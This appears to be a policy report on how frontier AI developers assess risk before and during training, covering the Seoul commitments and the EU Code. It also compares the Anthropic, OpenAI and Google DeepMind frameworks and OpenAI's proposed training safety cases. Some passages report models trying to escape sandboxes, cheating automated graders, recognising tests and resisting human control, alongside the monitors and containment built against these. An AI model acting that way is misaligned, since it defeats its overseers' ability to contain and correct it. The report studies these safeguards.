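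In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent leading developers requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and links the requests to the summer's incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. From the description, these appear to be the August safety requests rather than a new round.

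Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. According to Arab48, Virkkunen holds that the Act's rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. But the incidents happened during tests, and the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. If that exclusion applies to a model under test, the Commission will have trouble enforcing the Code's checks during training, because a company could argue that the Act did not yet apply. If Virkkunen is right, the Commission can ask a company what it expects its model to do once the main training run begins, months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

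## The Seoul commitments and what signatories did with them

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before training, though only "as appropriate". The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments more than a year before the EU's duties took effect. Most of the companies later published safety frameworks, but these deal mainly with testing models during or after training, and much less with forecasting what a planned model will do.

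### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA joined later.

The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, contains eight commitments under three outcomes. Outcome 1 covers the assessment and management of risk. Under it, each company undertakes to:

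- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training"
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close its models are to them
- explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by securing unreleased model weights
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds
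- keep investing in its ability to do all this

The words "as appropriate" apply only to the assessments before and during training. A signatory must always assess a model before deploying it, but can decide for itself whether a planned training run needs an assessment, how thorough that assessment should be, and who should do it.

On a strict reading, an assessment before training is appropriate whenever the run might produce a model near one of the company's thresholds. A company can't identify those runs without at least a rough forecast, so it would have to make a quick estimate for every large run and do the full assessment only where the estimate came out high. On a loose reading, which the text doesn't rule out, the assessment is appropriate when the company thinks so.

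The promise not to develop a dangerous model is a better argument for forecasting. A company that tests only finished models can refuse to release a dangerous one, but it has already developed it. Suppose a company's trial models suggest that its next run will cross the biological threshold, and its security won't be ready for six months. Taken at face value, the promise obliges the company to wait or to train a smaller model. A company that never made the forecast could start the same run without knowingly breaking the promise, so the promise gives a company in a hurry a reason not to forecast.

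The companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text sets no other deadline, including for assessments, and provides for no inspector or penalty. Signatories must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by saying that they take no part. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

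Some supporters saw the commitments as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

Eight of the 20 signatories did not publish the kind of framework they had promised. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

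### What a company could disclose before a run

The seventh Seoul commitment requires companies to be open about how they carry out the others, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They should still share the sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, combined this commitment with the first and listed what a company could disclose before a frontier run:

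- when training should start and end, and how much compute it should use
- what the pre-training data contain, such as biological sequences, and how the company protects them from tampering
- the expected capability level and risks, and whether the model will approach a threshold
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them, what powers them and how much computing power they have
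- how the company protects the run from theft and sabotage
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Governments would get time to prepare. A safety institute could keep staff free for the month when training ends, and a national cyber agency could help defend the data centre during the run. Belfield also wants schools, universities and job centres to get notice, and this is his main argument for making the dates public.

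Officials could also check the figures against each other. Suppose a company says it will train for 60 days on a cluster that could supply 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but expects to use only 1 × 10^25. Officials could ask how the rest of the cluster will be used. Belfield would also compare the expected capability level with the dates, compute and amount of data, using fitted curves known as scaling laws. This check is weaker because more of a model's ability now comes from post-training. Comparing the figures could reveal that a company had understated the size of a run, but a capability forecast could be consistent with all the other figures and still be wrong.

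A third use comes after training. If the company named its outside testers in March and promised them eight weeks, anyone could see at release whether it had given them only two.

For most items, Belfield asks companies to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society when deciding what to tell the public and what to tell only the government. For security, he more definitely suggests that the company could tell the public its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the government its RAND security level and the details. He sees little reason to keep the testers' names secret, since companies publish them after training anyway.

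As in his licensing proposal, Belfield answers the objection about extra work by arguing that companies already have the information. It is less certain that they have predictions of a model's capabilities. He reasons that companies need these predictions to meet their other Seoul commitments, but a company that reads "as appropriate" loosely may never have made the predictions.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection. A rival could estimate release dates from training dates and costs from compute, then adjust its own plans. Companies that exchanged such details privately might also break competition law, though Belfield thinks disclosure to the public or a government should avoid this problem. He is less worried about revealing the location of clusters, because a one-gigawatt data centre is hard to hide and, in his view, makes economic sense only for frontier training.

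### How the other signatories test their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-known policies. The other signatories differ widely in when they test and what they do if they find a danger they can't control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks as they stood that December, and some companies have revised theirs since.

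Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sets out a two-stage early-warning system. The company first looks for leading indicators, which are signs that a model may be acquiring a dangerous ability. It checks during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. A model that shows frontier capabilities then goes through a deeper assessment, which rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical. Under the 2026 version of the framework, Microsoft also models how an attack might unfold and identifies the technical bottlenecks. If a model can't help with a bottleneck, Microsoft can rule out that scenario early.

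A leading indicator measures a model that already exists. Microsoft can use it as a warning halfway through a run or to plan the next one, but it doesn't require the company to predict anything before training starts.

Amazon promises to evaluate its models during training and before deployment, and not to deploy a model that crosses a critical threshold unless it can make the model safe. METR lists eight companies with conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere are not among them, although all four promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control.

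Meta's original framework did include such a condition. Meta would run its first tests on an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and stop development if the model posed a critical risk that the company couldn't mitigate. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control to the risks Meta evaluates. The announcement covers pre-release testing and deployment decisions, but doesn't mention forecasts before training. Meta followed the new framework for its Muse Spark model, which it tested both with and without safeguards.

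Three smaller signatories chose different triggers. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and suggests using compute as an indicator. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, starts with cheap benchmarks. If its model scores below another company's model that is definitely under the danger threshold, G42 presumes its own model is too. Magic, which builds coding models, set its trigger at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. If a model passes that score at the end of a training run and Magic has no adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt further development until it has them.

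| Company | Earliest test described | When it tests further | If it can't control the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | During pre-training | At least every six months | Pauses development and deployment |
| Amazon | During training | Before major updates | Does not deploy |
| Meta, until April 2026 | First checkpoint | If the first tests show enough ability | Stops development |
| xAI, since June 2026 | During training, "as appropriate" | At least once a year | Does not proceed with development, sale or use |
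| G42 | Preliminary benchmarks | If the benchmarks can't rule out danger | Pauses development if security is too weak |
| Naver | Quarterly | Sooner after a sixfold gain | Does not deploy |
| Magic | End of a training run | After passing 50% on LiveCodeBench | Delays or pauses development in the worst case |

Every test in the table needs at least a partly trained model. These companies may well make forecasts when they plan a training run, since they have to decide how much to spend on it, but they haven't based these rules on those forecasts.

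*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats planned increases in model size as a factor in deciding when to assess a model. It also discusses how to identify training runs that need more evaluation. A company planning a run with ten times the compute of its last one could therefore schedule extra tests before it knew anything about the new model's abilities.

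### A template that starts with a forecast

The fitted curve S(C) described earlier comes from METR's template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The template is for developers whose models are still well behind the most advanced ones, and it makes forecasting a routine part of their work.

While a developer is behind the frontier, it runs inexpensive tests and uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute its models would need to pass two sets of thresholds, one for general ability and one for early signs of danger. METR suggests setting the danger thresholds well below the scores of human experts. For example, the average expert scores 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, so a developer might set its threshold at 15%. Staff regularly tell the chief executive when they expect the models to pass the thresholds, and the company discusses its estimates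 with an outside auditor every three to six months.

Stricter rules apply once a model passes either set of thresholds, or if the developer trains it specially on chemical or biological data. Before each increase in scale, the developer must then argue in a safety case that the next model won't cross a hazardous threshold for which it lacks safeguards. A third party must approve the case.

Suppose a developer's last model used 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, and the developer predicts from its curve that a model will cross the hazardous threshold at 5 × 10^25. To leave a margin for error, the reviewers approve training up to 3 × 10^25. The developer can do a run of 2 × 10^25, but for a run of 4 × 10^25 it would first need better safeguards or a new safety case. It must also repeat its full evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated,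 and at least every six months to catch improvements in post-training.

This comes close to a private version of the permits that Belfield proposed for governments. The developer has to satisfy someone else before it trains a larger model, although it writes the policy itself and can presumably choose the reviewer. The template also requires the company to halt if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting an evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities.

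METR warns that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models. The example scores also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, so a developer adopting the template now would have to choose new benchmarks. It could still keep the sequence of forecast, safety case and approval.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, grades the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One person scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all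 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median. xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%.

These grades are for documents, so a company could have strong internal practices and a thin framework, or make detailed promises and ignore them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an example of the second problem: xAI released Grok 4 without a document reporting the model's test results, although its framework had promised to share them. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so there is reason to treat G42's third place with some caution.

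The results on timing are more useful here than the overall ranking. Anthropic scored 100% for how precisely it specified the frequency of its evaluations, because it used both elapsed time and growth in compute. Naver scored 90%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, so outsiders could hardly tell from their frameworks when the next test was due. Seven also scored 10% or less on whether they allowed for improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolding. A forecast or test that omits these improvements would underestimate the model that people eventually use.

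A company can score high for testing frequency and still forecast badly. Naver, for example, could test every three months, as it promised, and fail to predict the results each time.

No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score. xAI earned it by stating that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which applies more to a running system than to training a new one. METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, and that seems the better reading.

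### How the wording has changed

The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, and xAI has revised its framework several times. According to SaferAI's researchers, xAI's February 2025 draft set specific capability thresholds and described what the company "would" do. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. In August, xAI (2025) published a final version without those thresholds, describing procedures it "may utilize". The researchers found no clear justification for the weaker wording, so xAI appears to have broken one of the few firm rules in the Seoul text.

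Laws have since influenced the framework. By December, xAI (2025) said it complied with California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June adopts the terms of the EU Code and much of its wording. xAI now says it will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The framework did not include this condition when METR made its comparison.

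The new version is still vague about the time before training. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, but it could plan and start more than one training run between assessments. It "may" run smaller evaluations at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a riskier use of the model or a reason to doubt an earlier assessment. It could have included a planned increase in compute, which it would know about before training began. Its risk analysis can draw on forecasts of general trends, but these need not concern the model it is about to train.

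The Seoul commitments have no expiry date and don't depend on renewal at later summits. But a signatory can cite their phrase "as appropriate" to explain why it assessed one planned training run and skipped another.

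## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess risk before and during training

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly test a model as it grows and use forecasts to support the tests. Their first policies, published in 2023 and 2024, called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. Later versions replaced these multiples with looser schedules. None of the three has made a capability forecast a general condition for starting a training run. Since September 2026, however, OpenAI has called for a written safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

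### The case for company-set checkpoints

If a developer plans to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one, forecasting the new model's capabilities before training means extrapolating from smaller models across the whole tenfold gap. If the developer also tests the new model during training, it can extrapolate from that model's own results, and only as far as the next test. When a prediction is wrong, the developer finds out within weeks.

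Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the kind of promise that accompanies such tests in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As with the if-then requirements in the EU Code's second draft, a model with a given capability must have specific safeguards, but the developer also promises to delay deployment or development if it needs more time to build them. For example, if a model could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help.

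A conditional promise like this requires little of a developer if the danger never arrives, so someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a weapon can accept it as readily as someone who expects that to happen next year. The two would probably disagree about a rule that delayed every large training run.

Companies can also act faster than a regulator. Engineers can stop a run within hours, and staff can replace a bad test as soon as they notice the problem. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, more than most legislatures could make to a law in that time.

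Safeguards can take longer to build than a model takes to train, so a company that relies on checkpoints still has to predict at least one threshold ahead. It also has to test often enough that a model can't go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

### What can happen between two checks

Suppose a developer tests its model each time effective compute quadruples. The test is scored out of 100, and the developer considers a model dangerous at 60. At 10^26 FLOP the model scores 38. In the past, scores have risen by 6 points with each doubling of effective compute, so the developer expects a score of 50 at the next check, two doublings later, and continues training.

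This time the ability improves abruptly, by 15 points per doubling. The run uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and the training method doesn't change, so effective compute grows at the same rate as actual compute.

| Day | Effective compute (FLOP) | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (check) | 1 × 10^26 | 38 | 38 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^26 | 44 | 53 |
| 35 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 47 | 60 |
| 60 (check) | 4 × 10^26 | 50 | 68 |

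The model crosses the threshold on day 35, but nobody knows until day 60, so for 25 days the company protects a dangerous model with security it chose for a harmless one.

If the company had checked at every doubling, it would also have tested the model on day 20. The score of 53 would have been below the threshold of 60 but nine points above the forecast, so the company could have brought the next test forward. If it had looked only at whether the model had passed the threshold, it would have waited for the next scheduled check, which was still on day 60, and the extra test would have made no difference. More frequent checks help most when the company has a written forecast to compare the results with.

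A company can also add a buffer, by acting at a lower alert score. If T is the dangerous score, b is the gain per doubling and k is the multiple of compute between checks, the alert score should be no higher than:

A = T − b × log₂(k)

With b = 6 and k = 4, the alert score is 48, so the model's score of 38 on day 0 doesn't trigger an alert. With b = 15, the alert score is 30, and the company would have acted before going any further. The buffer therefore only works if the company can forecast b well.

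Such abrupt improvements have happened. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research by Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The assessment concludes that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase or less. That would make Anthropic's fourfold spacing between evaluations potentially unsafe and OpenAI's twofold spacing wiser, if OpenAI could keep to it. The example shows that an ability can emerge this quickly, but not that a dangerous one has, because in-context learning wasn't dangerous in itself.

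Frequent testing takes a lot of skilled staff time, because each full round can take weeks. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a company would run three rounds if it tested at every fourfold increase, or six if it tested at every doubling.

### Anthropic's first policy and its buffer

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment could require Anthropic to stop a training run.

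Anthropic's policy called for full tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months to catch improvements in post-training. Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger stronger safeguards at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

The buffer was wider than the spacing between tests, but it didn't guarantee much notice. A model just outside the buffer at one check, a little more than six times below the threshold, would be only about 1.5 times below it after a fourfold increase, when the next check was due. Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, with compute and algorithmic efficiency each growing threefold. At that pace, a factor of 1.5 takes about two months, which is little time to finish a major security project. A single large training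 run could close the gap faster.

Anthropic also found that it couldn't measure the buffer. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, posted on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques, so staff had used observations and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

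The review also found that one round of evaluations finished three days late, and that some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The omissions matter more than the delay, because a test that underestimates a model's ability also makes any curve fitted to its results too low.

### The forecast in Anthropic's second version

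The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It also kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. The case had to include an informal forecast of how more scaling and further research would change the model's performance on the same tasks. For example, if Anthropic assessed a model in March and planned a larger run for June, the March assessment would include a judgement about how a model with more compute might perform, and managers could use it to decide what security the June run needed.

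But the forecast was part of the assessment of the existing model, so the June plan did not trigger a forecast of its own. An informal estimate made in March could miss a new training method that researchers adopted in May, and it was harder to check afterwards than a stated probability or a predicted score. Given what Anthropic had just admitted about its buffer, though, a precise number might have conveyed confidence that the company didn't have.

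### What replaced the pledge to pause

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4, the revision described here, followed on 8 July. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

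The two lists can differ greatly. For a model that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't misuse or steal it. That would probably require security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to more kinds of use.

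Firm promises to delay development now apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has such a model, or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
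- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

Both promises depend on forecasts, because Anthropic must judge what it will "imminently" develop and what its rivals will do soon. If the evidence about rivals is unclear, neither promise applies. A model that crossed the threshold for new biological weapons but couldn't automate research wouldn't trigger them either. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

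A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the ninefold illustration, doubling the speed would mean about 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the previous version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

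The policy no longer has a trigger based on effective compute. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some of those it uses internally. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

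If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. If growth accelerated to 81-fold a year, it would increase ninefold in six months. A schedule based on time therefore allows larger capability gains between reports as AI research speeds up, while one based on effective compute would require more frequent reports. These deadlines are for publication, and Anthropic may well test its models more often, but outsiders can't hold it to a testing schedule it hasn't published.

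The policy requires no separate forecast or risk assessment before a training run starts. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves "relevant" model development decisions, which could include starting a run. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on a risk report and any development plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already impose, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

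Anthropic is more candid about competition in the new policy than in the old one, and outsiders should learn more about the overall risk from its reports. But the new policy constrains training less. Anthropic promised in Seoul not to develop a model at all if it couldn't keep severe risks below its thresholds. The new policy firmly commits it to delay in only two competitive situations, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

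### OpenAI's first framework and its forecasts

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In the text reproduced by AGORA, OpenAI planned to keep a scorecard showing the risk level in each of several categories, and to look for dangers it hadn't thought of. The company would test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this involved fine-tuning the model to be dangerous, then testing it with and without safeguards.

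The trial version gave forecasts a larger role than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's first policy did. OpenAI would forecast how risks were likely to develop, so that it had time to prepare security and other safeguards. It would harden its security if its models reached a High level of risk, or even if it only forecast that they would. If it forecast a Critical level, it would have safeguards ready by the time a model reached that level.

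OpenAI also set one limit for releasing a model and a higher one for developing it further. The blogger thezvi welcomed this distinction in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He also pointed out that people will find abilities after release that no team can bring out beforehand, so a company has to extrapolate from its tests and set its thresholds accordingly. The same applies to further training, when the model is still changing.

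But OpenAI didn't promise a forecast for each training run, or say how accurate its forecasts had to be. If nobody predicted that a model would reach the Critical level, OpenAI would not have to start preparing until test results first indicated that it might.

### What OpenAI kept in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, had two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It required OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model that reached High. For a model that reached Critical, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. The framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards the Critical level needed.

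Forecasts had a narrower role in the framework. It mainly covered planned deployments, so OpenAI no longer scheduled assessments by the doubling of compute. If the company's forecasts and threat analysis suggested that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it would choose a checkpoint during development and assess the model there. OpenAI decided which training runs received this additional assessment.

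OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group could therefore recommend stopping a training run but couldn't stop one itself.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed this two weeks later in *Path to Astra*, stating that it believed Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and write attacks for them largely on its own.

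The evidence came from a model that OpenAI had already built. An accurate forecast before training could have given the company months to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed. Instead, OpenAI strengthened its requirements while work was already under way. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff couldn't proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

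### The rewrite after August 2026

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, it considered the original, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power for monitoring under the new controls at about 20%.

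OpenAI has since described parts of its new approach in separate posts. One of them, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training is part of the research stage, so the first review comes after a model exists and before employees use it for practical work.

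During the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. It now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape the system, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

OpenAI addresses its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The risk process in that document applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. Anthropic also uses separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from its own policy. Using separate documents could make it harder to enforce promises about training through SB 53, because a developer could argue that only the document it wrote for the law counts.

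### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something closer to a decision before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for requiring structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability. It was still writing a framework to put the practice into effect.

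The word "continuing" leaves some doubt about when the case is due. OpenAI had paused training shortly before, so it may have meant runs it wanted to resume. In *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, IT之家 interprets the guidelines as calling for the documents before reinforcement learning begins. That rule is more useful, because a case written after a run has started can still prevent later harm but comes too late to change the original plan.

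The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the internal or external deployment of a model. They don't cover the initial pre-training run either. One reason to start with reinforcement learning is that a model has more opportunity to cause harm during it, since it may act as an agent with tools and try many ways to complete a task. In pre-training, it mostly learns to predict text that others have written. But someone could steal the model after pre-training and train it further elsewhere, and a rule limited to OpenAI's own reinforcement learning would come too late to address that risk.

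The technical part of a case has to deal with three subjects:

- **Alignment**, or whether the model acts as its developers intend. The company reviews training tasks and the automated graders that score them, so that the model doesn't earn rewards by cheating. It tests whether the model behaves well, including in worst-case scenarios, and tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
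- **Containment.** The company tries to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model trains, using partly trained versions of frontier models. It also tests every service the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the affected run. The company stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

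Suppose a team wants to train an agent to find and fix software flaws. Its safety case might include a review of the practice tasks, an analysis of cheating in the previous run, the results of a week-long test in which earlier models tried to escape the sandbox, and the share of planted bad actions that the monitor caught. Reviewers could then compare what might go wrong with the evidence that the controls would stop it.

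Compared with the arguments that a developer might offer a licensing authority, OpenAI's case puts little weight on the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. This is sensible for a company whose models have already reached its highest level for cyberattacks. The case doesn't centre on a capability forecast either, but it needs one, because OpenAI tests the sandbox with models that exist before the run, and the sandbox must contain the stronger model that the run produces. If the agent's hacking ability improves quickly in training, a test from a month earlier may be weak evidence that the sandbox will still contain it.

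Several senior managers review the case, and each can veto the run. According to IT之家, they include the research lead or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case and any incident response, and the company should consider both when assessing their performance. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

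In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement, but he doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if the controls stopped it. This is a good point, because a blocked attempt shows that the alignment argument has failed and only containment is left. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the people who hold them aren't all at one level of management.

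### Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the example above, sixfold spacing would have left the dangerous model undetected for about 65 days instead of 25, unless the three-month interval ended first.

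To make up for the wide spacing between tests, Google DeepMind used early-warning evaluations, which were meant to alert it before a model reached a critical level. If the warning came before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. It therefore had more room to continue than Anthropic, which had pledged to pause.

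The February 2025 version dropped the numerical intervals and promised regular evaluations. Its alert threshold depended on whether a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, so every check required a short forecast. If staff expect quick progress, they need a lower alert threshold or an earlier test. Testing at a fixed multiple of compute would let outsiders see when a test was due, but the newer rule should work better if the staff's estimates are good.

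Another version in September 2025 added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers and discussed models that might resist human control in more detail. It also extended safety-case reviews from public launches to some large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. These reviews take place when a model is ready for use, later than the point OpenAI chose for its training cases.

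When a model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of the company's governance bodies review and approve the response plan, which could include stopping a training run. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a passage naming the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council as examples. In that passage, the councils have authority over the response to an alert, which doesn't by itself give them authority over a training run that starts without one.

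### Who can stop a run

In an early comparison of the three companies' policies, METR found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. All three set conditions for halting development and said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside bodies. The current rules still leave most decisions to the companies themselves.

| Policy | Required before a run starts | What triggers a check | Who can stop the run |
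|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No separate assessment; an officer approves "relevant" development decisions | A three-to-six-month reporting cycle, or a much riskier internal model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must approve some risk reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | No general assessment; safeguards for models at the Critical level | A planned deployment, or a checkpoint chosen because of a forecast | Senior management, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
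| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | A safety case, if "continuing" includes starting | Live monitoring and alerts | Several senior managers, each with a veto; an automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | No general assessment | Regular early-warning evaluations | Governance bodies, through the response plan |

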